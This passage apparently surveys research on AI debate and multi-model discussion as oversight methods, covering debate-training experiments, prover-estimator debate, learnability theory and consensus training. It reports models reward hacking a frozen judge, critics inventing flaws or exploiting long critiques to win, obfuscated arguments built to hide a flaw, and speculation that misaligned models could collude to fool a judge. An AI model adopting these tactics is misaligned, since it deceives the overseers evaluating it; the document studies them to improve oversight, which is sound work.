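Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily as the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers. They call this exploitation of the judge "reward hacking". With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

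One late solution from the baseline shows the kind of wrong answer the judge began to accept. In the problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2^7 = 128. It assumed that letter 9 arrives next and goes first. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some of the others before it arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. The judge repeated the solver's argument approvingly and accepted 128.

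In the baseline, the judge's written evaluations also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial. The judge's weights were frozen, so the solver's writing must have caused the change.

The coefficient could fall without exploitation. As a solver improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to spot, and any judge would then do worse. But that can't explain why the baseline solver's own accuracy fell while its reward rose. The stable coefficient under debate may also be more impressive than it sounds, because the judge may have faced harder cases later in training.

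In a debate from late in training, the critique gave the judge something specific to check. The task is to find the smallest possible value of E × F, where E = x/y + y/z + z/x, F = y/x + z/y + x/z, E + F = 8, and x, y and z are positive. The solver showed that E is at least about 3.62, assumed that it could equal this bound, and got about 15.86. The critic objected that no positive x, y and z reach the bound. The judge confirmed this and ruled for the critic. It worked out that the three ratios in E would all have to be equal, and since their product is always 1, each would have to be 1, making E equal to 3 rather than 3.62.

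The true minimum is about 15.97. The judge tried and failed to find it over several paragraphs, but the critique let it confirm a flaw in the solution without knowing the minimum.

The critic also attacked correct solutions. In one debate about a logarithm problem, it claimed that the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge went through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the solution.

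The result may depend on training details. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which the solver's answers improved while its critic learned to exploit the judge.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This would be expected, because if the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both earn close to zero and the solver has nothing to learn from.

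Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage partly to the order of play, because the critic can adapt its attack to the solution while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. Irving and colleagues had foreseen that the order might matter and suggested giving the disadvantaged side bonus points, as in the board game Go. Kenton and colleagues instead limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward when a critique exceeded the limit. Accuracy was similar at all three limits.

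Even with a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The word limit is a crude restraint because it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. A critique like the one about the bound on E fits easily into 100 words, but an explanation of a flaw in the middle of a long case analysis might not.

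The critic's instructions mattered much less than its reward. One prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never say that the solution was correct. The critic often conceded early in training, but later it rarely did under either prompt, because conceding to a correct solution earns almost nothing when the reward is 1 − r.

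In the original proposal, both debaters could defend the same answer. The DeepMind critic instead earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so when the solution is right, the critic is rewarded for misleading the judge.

Other ways of restraining the solver failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline. In preliminary runs, an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

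### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer work through most problems itself and had to rely more on what the players wrote.

With the weaker judge, the solver exploited the judge much sooner in the baseline. A critique slowed this, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the solver nearly matched its accuracy under the stronger judge with a critique alone. Rebuttals had not helped under the stronger judge in preliminary tests. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that later speeches rarely changed a verdict when the debaters were not being trained.

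The weaker judge was easily swayed by false objections. A rebuttal gave the solver a chance to answer them and improved the verdicts, but it did not make the debate more honest. Both players also became more combative, using more emphasis and accusation.

In another test, the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate, even though the judge's verdicts were worse. The researchers told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and told the critic to steer the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The solver soon stopped following its instruction and went back to solving the problems, but the critic kept inventing flaws.

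This can happen because a reward only has to favour right answers on average. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. The signal strength J, used earlier for answer labels, is then 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3. The solver learns more slowly than it would with a perfect judge but still in the right direction, so its improvement is not evidence of a better judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that how fast the judge's reliability declines matters more than how reliable it is at the start.

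### Training the critic alone

To see how learning progressed, the researchers had versions of the solver and critic from neighbouring points in training play each other. The solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic about 25%. There was no clear sign of the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. But the critic's early plateau left open whether it could have learned more.

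They therefore froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. In one experiment, the critic earned reward when it assessed the solution correctly. It learned to classify solutions with reasonable accuracy, including on problems it had not trained on. In the other experiment, the critic earned reward when the frozen judge reached the right verdict after reading its critique, and it improved only slowly.

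The two rewards measure different things, so the learning curves can't be compared point by point. The task of convincing the judge also differs from ordinary debate, because the critic has to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Even so, the results suggest that the model could learn to recognise wrong answers much more easily than to pass that knowledge on.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too stubborn. If the judge keeps its initial opinion whatever the critic writes, good and bad critiques earn the same reward. Noise can also make good and bad critiques hard to distinguish. When each vote is equally likely to be right or wrong, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18. A critique that raised the chance of a correct vote from 50% to 60% would add only 0.10 to the average reward, so the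 critic would need many examples to learn that such critiques help.

The critic may also be part of the problem. If it classifies solutions by comparing answers, it can detect a wrong answer without locating the error that led to it, so it has no flaw to show the judge. Saunders and colleagues' models had a similar weakness.

Giving the trained critic's texts to a much stronger judge would help distinguish these explanations. If the texts convinced the stronger judge for good reasons, the frozen judge was the obstacle. If the stronger judge found that they named the wrong flaw or none at all, the critic had learned to recognise wrong answers without learning to criticise the solutions.

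Either way, the experiment limits what one can expect from debate with a fixed judge, because a better critic helps only as far as the judge can follow its arguments. In ordinary debate, the critic is rewarded for winning whether or not it is right, so training puts even less pressure on it to learn to tell good solutions from bad ones.

### What improved and what did not

Debate clearly improved production over the baseline, mostly by preventing the later decline. It also made the judge's verdicts during training better than they would have been without a critic.

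But the judge's weights never changed, so its ability to evaluate solutions can't have changed either. If the researchers had shown it the same solution before and after training, with no critique, its verdicts would have differed only by chance. Debate gave the judge better material to work with and kept the solver from learning to make errors the judge would miss. Since the solver improved and the judge stayed the same, the gap between what the solver could produce and what the judge could evaluate unaided grew.

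Debate training might have made the larger model a better evaluator, because the model also played the critic. Kenton and colleagues did not test this. They could do so by having the model judge a fixed set of other models' solutions before and after debate training, and doing the same with the model trained on true answers. If debate training improved judgment more, that would be evidence that practice at criticism improves evaluation beyond what practice at solving problems does.

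Checking was also harder because the solver won if its final answer was right, whatever the quality of its reasoning. A judge that found a flaw in the reasoning still couldn't be sure the solver should lose, since the answer might be right anyway. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which reduces the advantage of using debate.

An example from early in training shows this going badly. The problem asks for the smallest whole number n such that n and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. The right answer is 4096. The solver tried one approach, wrote that every case it had checked failed, and then gave 1024 as its answer without explanation. A judge that evaluated the solver's reasoning could have rejected it at once. The DeepMind judge instead set out to test 1024. It miscalculated the rounded eighth root as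 1, ran into contradictions, and at one point wrote that 1024 was the known correct answer. Eventually it found that the rounded eighth root is 2, the same as the seventh, and ruled against the solver.

Under the same rule, the flawed solution to Sun and colleagues' bike-trip problem should win, because its answer of 25 miles is correct. A critic that pointed out the missing 15 miles would be right about the reasoning but should lose. In practice it might win, since Kenton and colleagues found that objections to skipped steps often persuaded the judge. They would then count the judge's rejection of the solution as an error. The experiment therefore can't show whether a critic helps a judge resist answer confirmation bias.

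Debate training is well suited to testing this because its rewards come from the judge and need no labels. The researchers could tell the judge to assess the reasoning. They would need experts to grade only the solutions used to measure the results.

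## Debate training that improved answers but not judging

In DeepMind's experiment, a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues, the solver's answers also improved, but the judge's verdicts got much worse.

### A critic that learned to win

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, as both solver and critic on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and training never changed its weights.

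They tried two forms of debate. In the short form, the judge read a solution and a critique. In the long form, the solver also wrote a rebuttal and the critic then made a final speech. For comparison, they trained one solver on correct answers and another on the judge's verdicts without a critic.

All four solvers became more accurate on held-out problems. The final accuracy of the two trained by debate was between that of the solver trained without a critic and that of the one trained on correct answers. When the researchers replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the Qwen model, the four methods reached similar accuracy. The Qwen judge had classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

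In the long debates, by contrast, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were correct, and to exploit having the last word. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

The critic exploited the judge, whose main error was rejecting correct answers. In DeepMind's baseline, the solver had exploited the judge, which led it to accept wrong ones.

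The accuracy results are preliminary because they come from one run per method, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the solver without a critic. They also did not try an untrained critic, so it is unclear whether training the critic helped the solver. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiment, optimising the critic gave no clear gain over using an unoptimised one.

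### How worse verdicts can still improve answers

Wells and colleagues had the solver attempt each problem eight times and subtracted their average reward from the reward for each attempt. If the critic's attacks lower the reward for every attempt by the same amount, the subtraction cancels their effect.

Suppose the judge accepts right solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and a share p of the attempts are right. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. After subtraction, the expected rewards are

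right solution: (1 − p)(a − b)

wrong solution: −p(a − b).

As with DeepMind's misled judge, training favours correct solutions as long as the signal strength J, here a − b, is positive. The table gives an invented example in which six of the eight attempts are correct.

| Stage of training | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | Expected reward, right | Expected reward, wrong |
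|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 30% | 85% | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| Late | 30% | 5% | 46% | +0.06 | −0.19 |

Late in training, the judge is less accurate than a coin toss, but its verdicts still push the solver toward correct answers, a little under half as strongly as they did at first.

Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the verdicts. Wells and colleagues limited each piece of writing, including the private reasoning, to 768 tokens. A solver that often reaches this limit can become more accurate by learning to reason more briefly, and almost any reward that favours finished solutions would train it to do so. Testing the trained solvers without the limit would show how much of the gain remains.

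Wells and colleagues did not test the trained model as a judge, and their experiment gives no reason to think that the model became better at evaluating solutions. Once harsh criticism wins against both right and wrong solutions, a critic gains little by telling them apart.

### Why DeepMind's judge held up better

Wells and colleagues blame two features of their game. The critic earns reward only by getting the solution rejected, and it speaks last. DeepMind's main experiment had both features too, so they may explain why critics try to exploit judges but can't explain why the two results differ.

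Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems mattered. The Qwen model had nearly mastered its dataset before training began. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a critic that objects only to wrong solutions can win at most 10% of its debates, and could win more only by misleading the judge. DeepMind's solver began slightly below 66.7% accuracy, so an honest critic could have won about a third of the time. A critic would therefore have more to gain from bluffing on easy problems, but nobody has tested this by running the same game on easy and hard problems.

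Kenton and colleagues also think that Wells and colleagues capped the model's reasoning because the problems were too easy for it. Whatever the reason, the cap may have hurt the critic, because a critic that has to stop reasoning before it finds the flaw can only bluff or give up. Nobody has tested this either.

The third difference is the limit on critique length, which affects the balance between the players. DeepMind allowed critiques of at most 150 words. Wells and colleagues limited them only by the 768-token cap, which leaves room for over 500 words. This is the only one of the three differences that anyone has tested. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics without a word limit soon won almost every debate.

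The judge's strength probably matters too. Both teams varied it, and in both cases the stronger judge performed better. A 2026 study by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, posted on LessWrong, found that weaker judges slowed improvement in one debate setting and longer debates slowed it in another.

A next step would be to repeat Wells and colleagues' experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques. A full run cost them only about $250. If the judge then stayed reliable, the easy problems and short reasoning could not have been the main cause.

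### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In both experiments, the judge could read the entire solution. Debate is also supposed to work for arguments too long for the judge to read, because the debaters lead the judge to the one step that matters. This requires the honest debater to know which step is wrong.

In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game, an opponent that can't count the primes has to guess which half of the range has the wrong count. If only one half is wrong each time, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

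An obfuscated argument exploits this weakness by supporting a false conclusion through many steps. Both debaters can tell that some step is wrong, but neither can find it with reasonable effort.

The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds them quickly. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can tell that one of the claims about the ranges is false, but to show which, it would have to factor the number. A widely used form of encryption is secure only if this is infeasible.

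The problem also occurs outside number theory. In experiments in 2020, people debated physics questions, and the dishonest side could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The judge can't reject a long argument just because the opponent says it contains a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent can say the same of an honest argument. If the judge checks a few steps, they will probably all be correct whether or not the argument is honest.

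One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives up the main benefit of debate, which was not having to spell out every step.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol removes the need for the opponent to find the mistake. One player, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

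In each round, the prover earns

w × a × (z − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim. The prover sets a to +1 to mark p as too low, −1 to mark it as too high, and 0 to mark it as about right. The protocol draws true-or-false answers for the subclaims from the estimator's probabilities, then sets z to 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 otherwise. In the last round, the person's judgment determines z instead. The stake w rises each round, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

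Suppose the prover falsely claims that a huge number has no prime factor up to its square root, and splits this range into ten parts. The fast test shows the estimator that there is a factor, but not where it is. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, with exactly one of them false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by challenging the estimate for the main claim.

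The prover can then pick one of the ten parts and say that 90% is too low. If it doesn't know where the factor is either, it is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1, and wrong one time in ten and loses 0.9. Ignoring the stake, its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can gain from lying only if it knows something about where the flaw is that the estimator doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can limit the prover's average gain from lying to nearly zero, using not much more computation than the prover.

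The rising stakes protect an honest prover. An estimator that doubts a true claim has to keep its later estimates consistent with that doubt. Eventually it must correct its estimates or face a person's judgment, and the prover then gains more than it has lost.

### Why proofs are a hard case

The protection for honest provers depends on the argument being stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

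Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Rejecting the conclusion while doubting each study as little as possible would mean giving each of the 40 a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. ρ would still be 4 with 600 studies in the same proportions.

A mathematical proof tolerates less error because every step must be correct. A dishonest estimator can reject a ten-step proof by claiming that exactly one step is wrong and giving each step a 10% chance of being wrong. This makes ρ equal to 10, or 100 for a 100-step proof. A correct proof then looks much like the obfuscated argument about factors.

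In a debate with d levels, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if it can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. With three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator has to keep a liar's average gain below that amount to make honesty the better strategy. The computation in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof grows with the inverse square of the permitted gain, so it is about 1,500 times greater when ρ is 10 than when ρ is 4. It also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so that number has to be small.

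If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, it may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol still doesn't reward false claims. They corrected the main theorem in a 2026 revision, after finding that the original definition of stability did not support it.

The protocol also requires less of an evaluator than criticism does, because the estimator can win by expressing the right amount of doubt without saying what is wrong with an argument. Even if training worked as the theory predicts, it might produce a model that doubts arguments to the right degree but can't explain why.

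### An attempt to train the two players

Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol with real models in *When Debate Fails*. They trained separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator, and also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The debates covered multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Stronger commercial models replaced the human judge.

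In the theory, the estimator receives the opposite of the prover's reward. Guan and Hou instead trained it directly on labels from the stronger models. For a subclaim with estimated probability p, the penalty was (y − p)², where y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth round.

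Neither player learned much. The table compares what the theory assumes with what happened.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Its penalty fluctuated without steady improvement |
| The prover splits claims in a stable way | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each player finds a good response to the other | The prover barely changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
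| The final judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In a published debate from the 3-billion-parameter pair, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the original claim. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that a theoretical incentive to be honest doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find honest strategies. That is true, but their experiment is weak evidence about the protocol's incentives. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment can't show what strategies those incentives would have produced. They argue that the failure was structural and not merely a result of small models, yet they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy labels among the likely causes. The subclaims were also so incoherent that even a good estimator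 would have had trouble with them.

They also never tested obfuscation, because they had no set of arguments with hidden flaws. They recommend first training the estimator alone on a clean set of subclaims, and bringing back the prover only once the estimator's probabilities are reliable. This would at least separate the difficulty of estimating probabilities from the difficulty of training two players at once.

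### What debaters can learn from verdicts

Most theory about debate is about what the players would do if they already knew how to win. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study whether the players could learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer gives an answer, two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge rules. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge, and they never see the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count the proposer's wrong answers.

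One example shows that trying to win is not always enough. The same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer has two possible arguments. If the proposer uses the conclusive one, the judge gives the true answer whatever the opponent replies. If the proposer uses the other, which settles nothing, the judge gives whichever answer the opponent's reply supports.

Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument, which happens a quarter of the time if it chooses at random. If the opponent doesn't object, the proposer wins, so it can keep giving the wrong answer forever. If the opponent always objected, the proposer would lose and try something else, and would give at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

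An opponent judged by the usual worst-case measure of losses has no reason to object, because a proposer with an unanswerable argument would beat it in every round whatever it did. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided.

Even this doesn't always work. In another example, the debaters know the right answer to almost every question in advance, but the proposer must also choose between two arguments for it. The proposer can't tell which to pick, and loses if it picks the wrong one. Opposed debaters who minimise their avoidable losses can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

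Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperation in training. But their cooperative debaters already share the goal of giving right answers, and debate is meant for models that may not have that goal. Kenton and colleagues note that models that are already somewhat misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

Wrong verdicts can also cause a larger number of mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, a learner can keep its mistakes close to the number of wrong labels, plus a smaller term. In debate, mistakes can grow with k × d, where k is the number of wrong verdicts and d is the number of mistakes the learner would make with a perfect judge. In one simple case, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a perfect judge, however long they play, but can be made to give at least 150 wrong answers when the judge gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts.

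This may be consistent with Wells and colleagues' experiment, where the solver improved despite many wrong verdicts. In the theory, the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm. The critic in the experiment seems to have attacked right and wrong solutions alike, which would have weakened the training signal without reversing it. If the critic had learned to get right solutions rejected more often than wrong ones, the same training would have made the solver's answers worse.

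## Training on discussion among several models

Several models can also answer the same question, read each other's reasoning, revise their answers and then vote. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", but "discussion" describes it better, since there is no judge and no model has to attack or defend a particular answer. Groups often answer more accurately than any one member, but that alone doesn't show that the members check each other.

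### What voting achieves on its own

Suppose five solvers are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%.

The group gains eight points even though no solver has read another's work. It does even better if the wrong answers vary, because the right answer then only has to be the most common one. Voting also amplifies shared mistakes. If each solver is right 40% of the time and those who are wrong all give the same answer, the group is right only 32% of the time.

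A fair test of discussion therefore compares it with a vote on the first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran this comparison with five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, using three forms of discussion at three lengths each. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One copy | Vote without discussion | Best discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
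| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

For the Qwen model, voting beat discussion only because of a set of arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and the best overall discussion method scored 76%. On the other six sets, voting and discussion were about level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. The Llama model did better with voting even when the arithmetic problems were excluded. Discussion did not clearly improve on voting for either model.

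### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how solvers change their minds. Picture a solver's belief as a pile of counters, three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It reads five answers, including its own, and adds a counter for each. If the other solvers are also right 60% of the time, three of the five new counters will on average be for the right answer. The expected share is then

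(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%.

A lucky round with four right answers raises the share to 70%, and an unlucky one with two lowers it to 50%, but these changes cancel out on average. If p_t is the solver's chance of being right after round t, then

E[p_t | earlier rounds] = p_{t−1}.

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The vote can even get slightly worse. All five solvers read the same answers, so they become more accurate or less accurate together. In this example, each solver is still right 60% of the time after one round, but the majority's accuracy falls from 68.3% to 66.7%.

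The theorem assumes that solvers count answers and ignore the arguments for them. It therefore shows what discussion achieves when no solver checks another's reasoning, but not whether real models do check. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

They also estimated what perfect checking would add, by using the answer key to stop any copy from abandoning a right answer. After five rounds of discussion, this raised the Qwen group's accuracy from about 71% to 83%. Two versions that favoured the majority's answer instead of using the key reached 75 to 76%, slightly below a plain vote.

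### When stronger models give way

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from models of different ability (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B) and gave them two rounds of discussion. The table shows the accuracy of each group's vote before and after discussion on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

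| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

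When Wynn and colleagues replaced one of three Llama models with Mistral, discussion lowered accuracy about twice as much, even though the stronger Llama models were still in the majority. On CommonsenseQA, all ten groups they tried did worse after discussion. The figures come from five samples of 100 questions, so the smaller drops could be chance. The group with one model of each kind improved on two of the three tests, so including a weaker model doesn't always do harm.

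Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. That alone doesn't prove they are too easily swayed, because a solver that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 and changes a tenth of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones loses eight right answers and gains at most two. Stronger evidence is that the models were most likely to drop a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. In groups of people working on the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, the group usually adopts the right answer even when only one member starts with it.

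Wynn and colleagues suspected that the models were being sycophantic toward each other, so they told the models that only correct answers would earn a payoff. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes. An incentive to be correct doesn't help a model that can't tell which argument is wrong, although an instruction is also a much weaker incentive than a training reward.

### Training on the group's consensus

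*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes MACA, a method that uses discussion to produce training data. Three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's responses and answer again. The final responses are then sorted by whether they agree with the majority's answer, without using the true answer.

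They tried several ways of training on these two piles. The simplest gives a new response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority's and 0 otherwise. Another, which worked best for the largest model, pairs an agreeing response y⁺ with a dissenting one y⁻ and minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is that probability before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the agreeing response becomes more likely relative to the dissenting one. The table shows this version's results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The group figures are for the vote after discussion.

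| Problems | One copy, before | One copy, after | Group, before | Group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 22.9% | 46.0% | 32.8% | 59.7% |
| GSM8K | 57.9% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
| MathQA | 29.7% | 51.2% | 44.6% | 69.3% |

Gains varied widely between models. With the same training, a group of 3-billion-parameter Llama models improved from 21.6% to 63.1% on MathQA. A 4-billion-parameter Phi model did not improve on MATH when working alone, and its group improved by only 2.3 points.

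Some of these gains probably come from learning to be brief. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and the untrained models sometimes reached the limit before giving an answer. Wynn and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, and an untrained Llama model of the same size scored 76.4% on GSM8K, almost as high as Samanta and colleagues' model after training, though the two studies used different questions and settings. Samanta and colleagues also report that the improvements persist without the limit, so brevity can't be the whole explanation.

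Letting the models read each other's reasoning during training helped less than one might expect. In one comparison on GSM8K, the Llama group scored 81.6% when trained without the other copies' reasoning in the prompt and 83.0% when trained with it. For two smaller models, including it added 2.6 and 3.2 points.

The group's consensus can replace the answer key because it is right often enough. With the simple reward, groups of Llama models reached 44.8% on MATH when trained on the consensus and 48.6% when trained on true answers. On GSM8K, training on the consensus did slightly better, with 84.2% against 83.2%. But when the majority is wrong, training on the consensus rewards the wrong answer. In one published discussion, three copies of a model had to work out how far a car could go on a 12-gallon tank if it had used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. One copy correctly calculated 25 × 12 =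 300 miles, but the other two answered 48, which became the consensus. Training on this discussion would discourage the correct calculation.

After training, all three copies immediately answered 300 and praised each other's method. They had become better at solving the problem, so there was no mistake left to catch. The main results measure accuracy and agreement, and likewise don't show whether a model can tell a flawed argument from a sound one. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly supervise the reasoning steps.

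### Training a model to revise after seeing a rival solution

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly to revise its solutions. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who developed RISE.) In their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, the model writes eight solutions to a problem. The method picks two of them, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. It then presents one to the model as its own earlier work and the other as another model's.

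The model is prompted to list where the two solutions conflict, criticise the conflicting steps, and defend or change its answer. It writes four or eight such revisions. Each first solution and revision gets a reward of +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the critique itself gets no reward.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems for the version that pairs the two most common answers. Each group consists of five copies and holds one round of discussion. The baseline is the same reinforcement learning without the revisions.

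| Model | Training | One copy | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Baseline | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With revision | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Baseline | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | With revision | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Baseline | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | With revision | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

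For the two larger models, discussion was nearly useless before this training and added 3.5 and 4.9 points after it. These gains are measured against a vote by the same five copies, so voting can't explain them. Extra computation can't either, because the 4-billion-parameter model reached 55.8% after 125 steps of the new training, which used fewer resources than the baseline's 200 steps. However, the averages give three small sets of problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500, where discussion still lowered this model's accuracy by about a point. On four sets of questions outside mathematics, discussion added only 0.2 points.

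Liu and colleagues also measured the revisions directly on the 4-billion-parameter model. On average, the share of answers that changed from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and the share that changed from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. The trained model could achieve this by finding errors in the solutions it reads, or by solving the problem again and keeping whichever answer matched.

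A second measure comes closer to error detection. A language model scored the critiques on four criteria, for a maximum of nine points.

| Criterion | Maximum | Baseline | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the real disagreement | 2 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Critique is correct | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Critique is specific | 2 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Engages with the other solution and revises sensibly | 2 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

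The critiques became noticeably more specific but only a little more correct, and they still earned less than a third of the points for correctness. The task closely resembles the training prompt, which asks the model to identify conflicts, criticize each step and make a decision, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. People would need to grade a sample of critiques to determine how much of the improvement is better mathematics.

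Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that training on discussion improves a kind of evaluation. The 4-billion-parameter model became only 1.3 points better at solving problems alone, but its group gained 3.4 points more from discussion than the baseline group did. The model seems to have learned to choose better between rival solutions. This is easier than judging a single argument, because when two answers differ, the reader already knows that at least one solution is wrong.

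### Why more rounds stop helping

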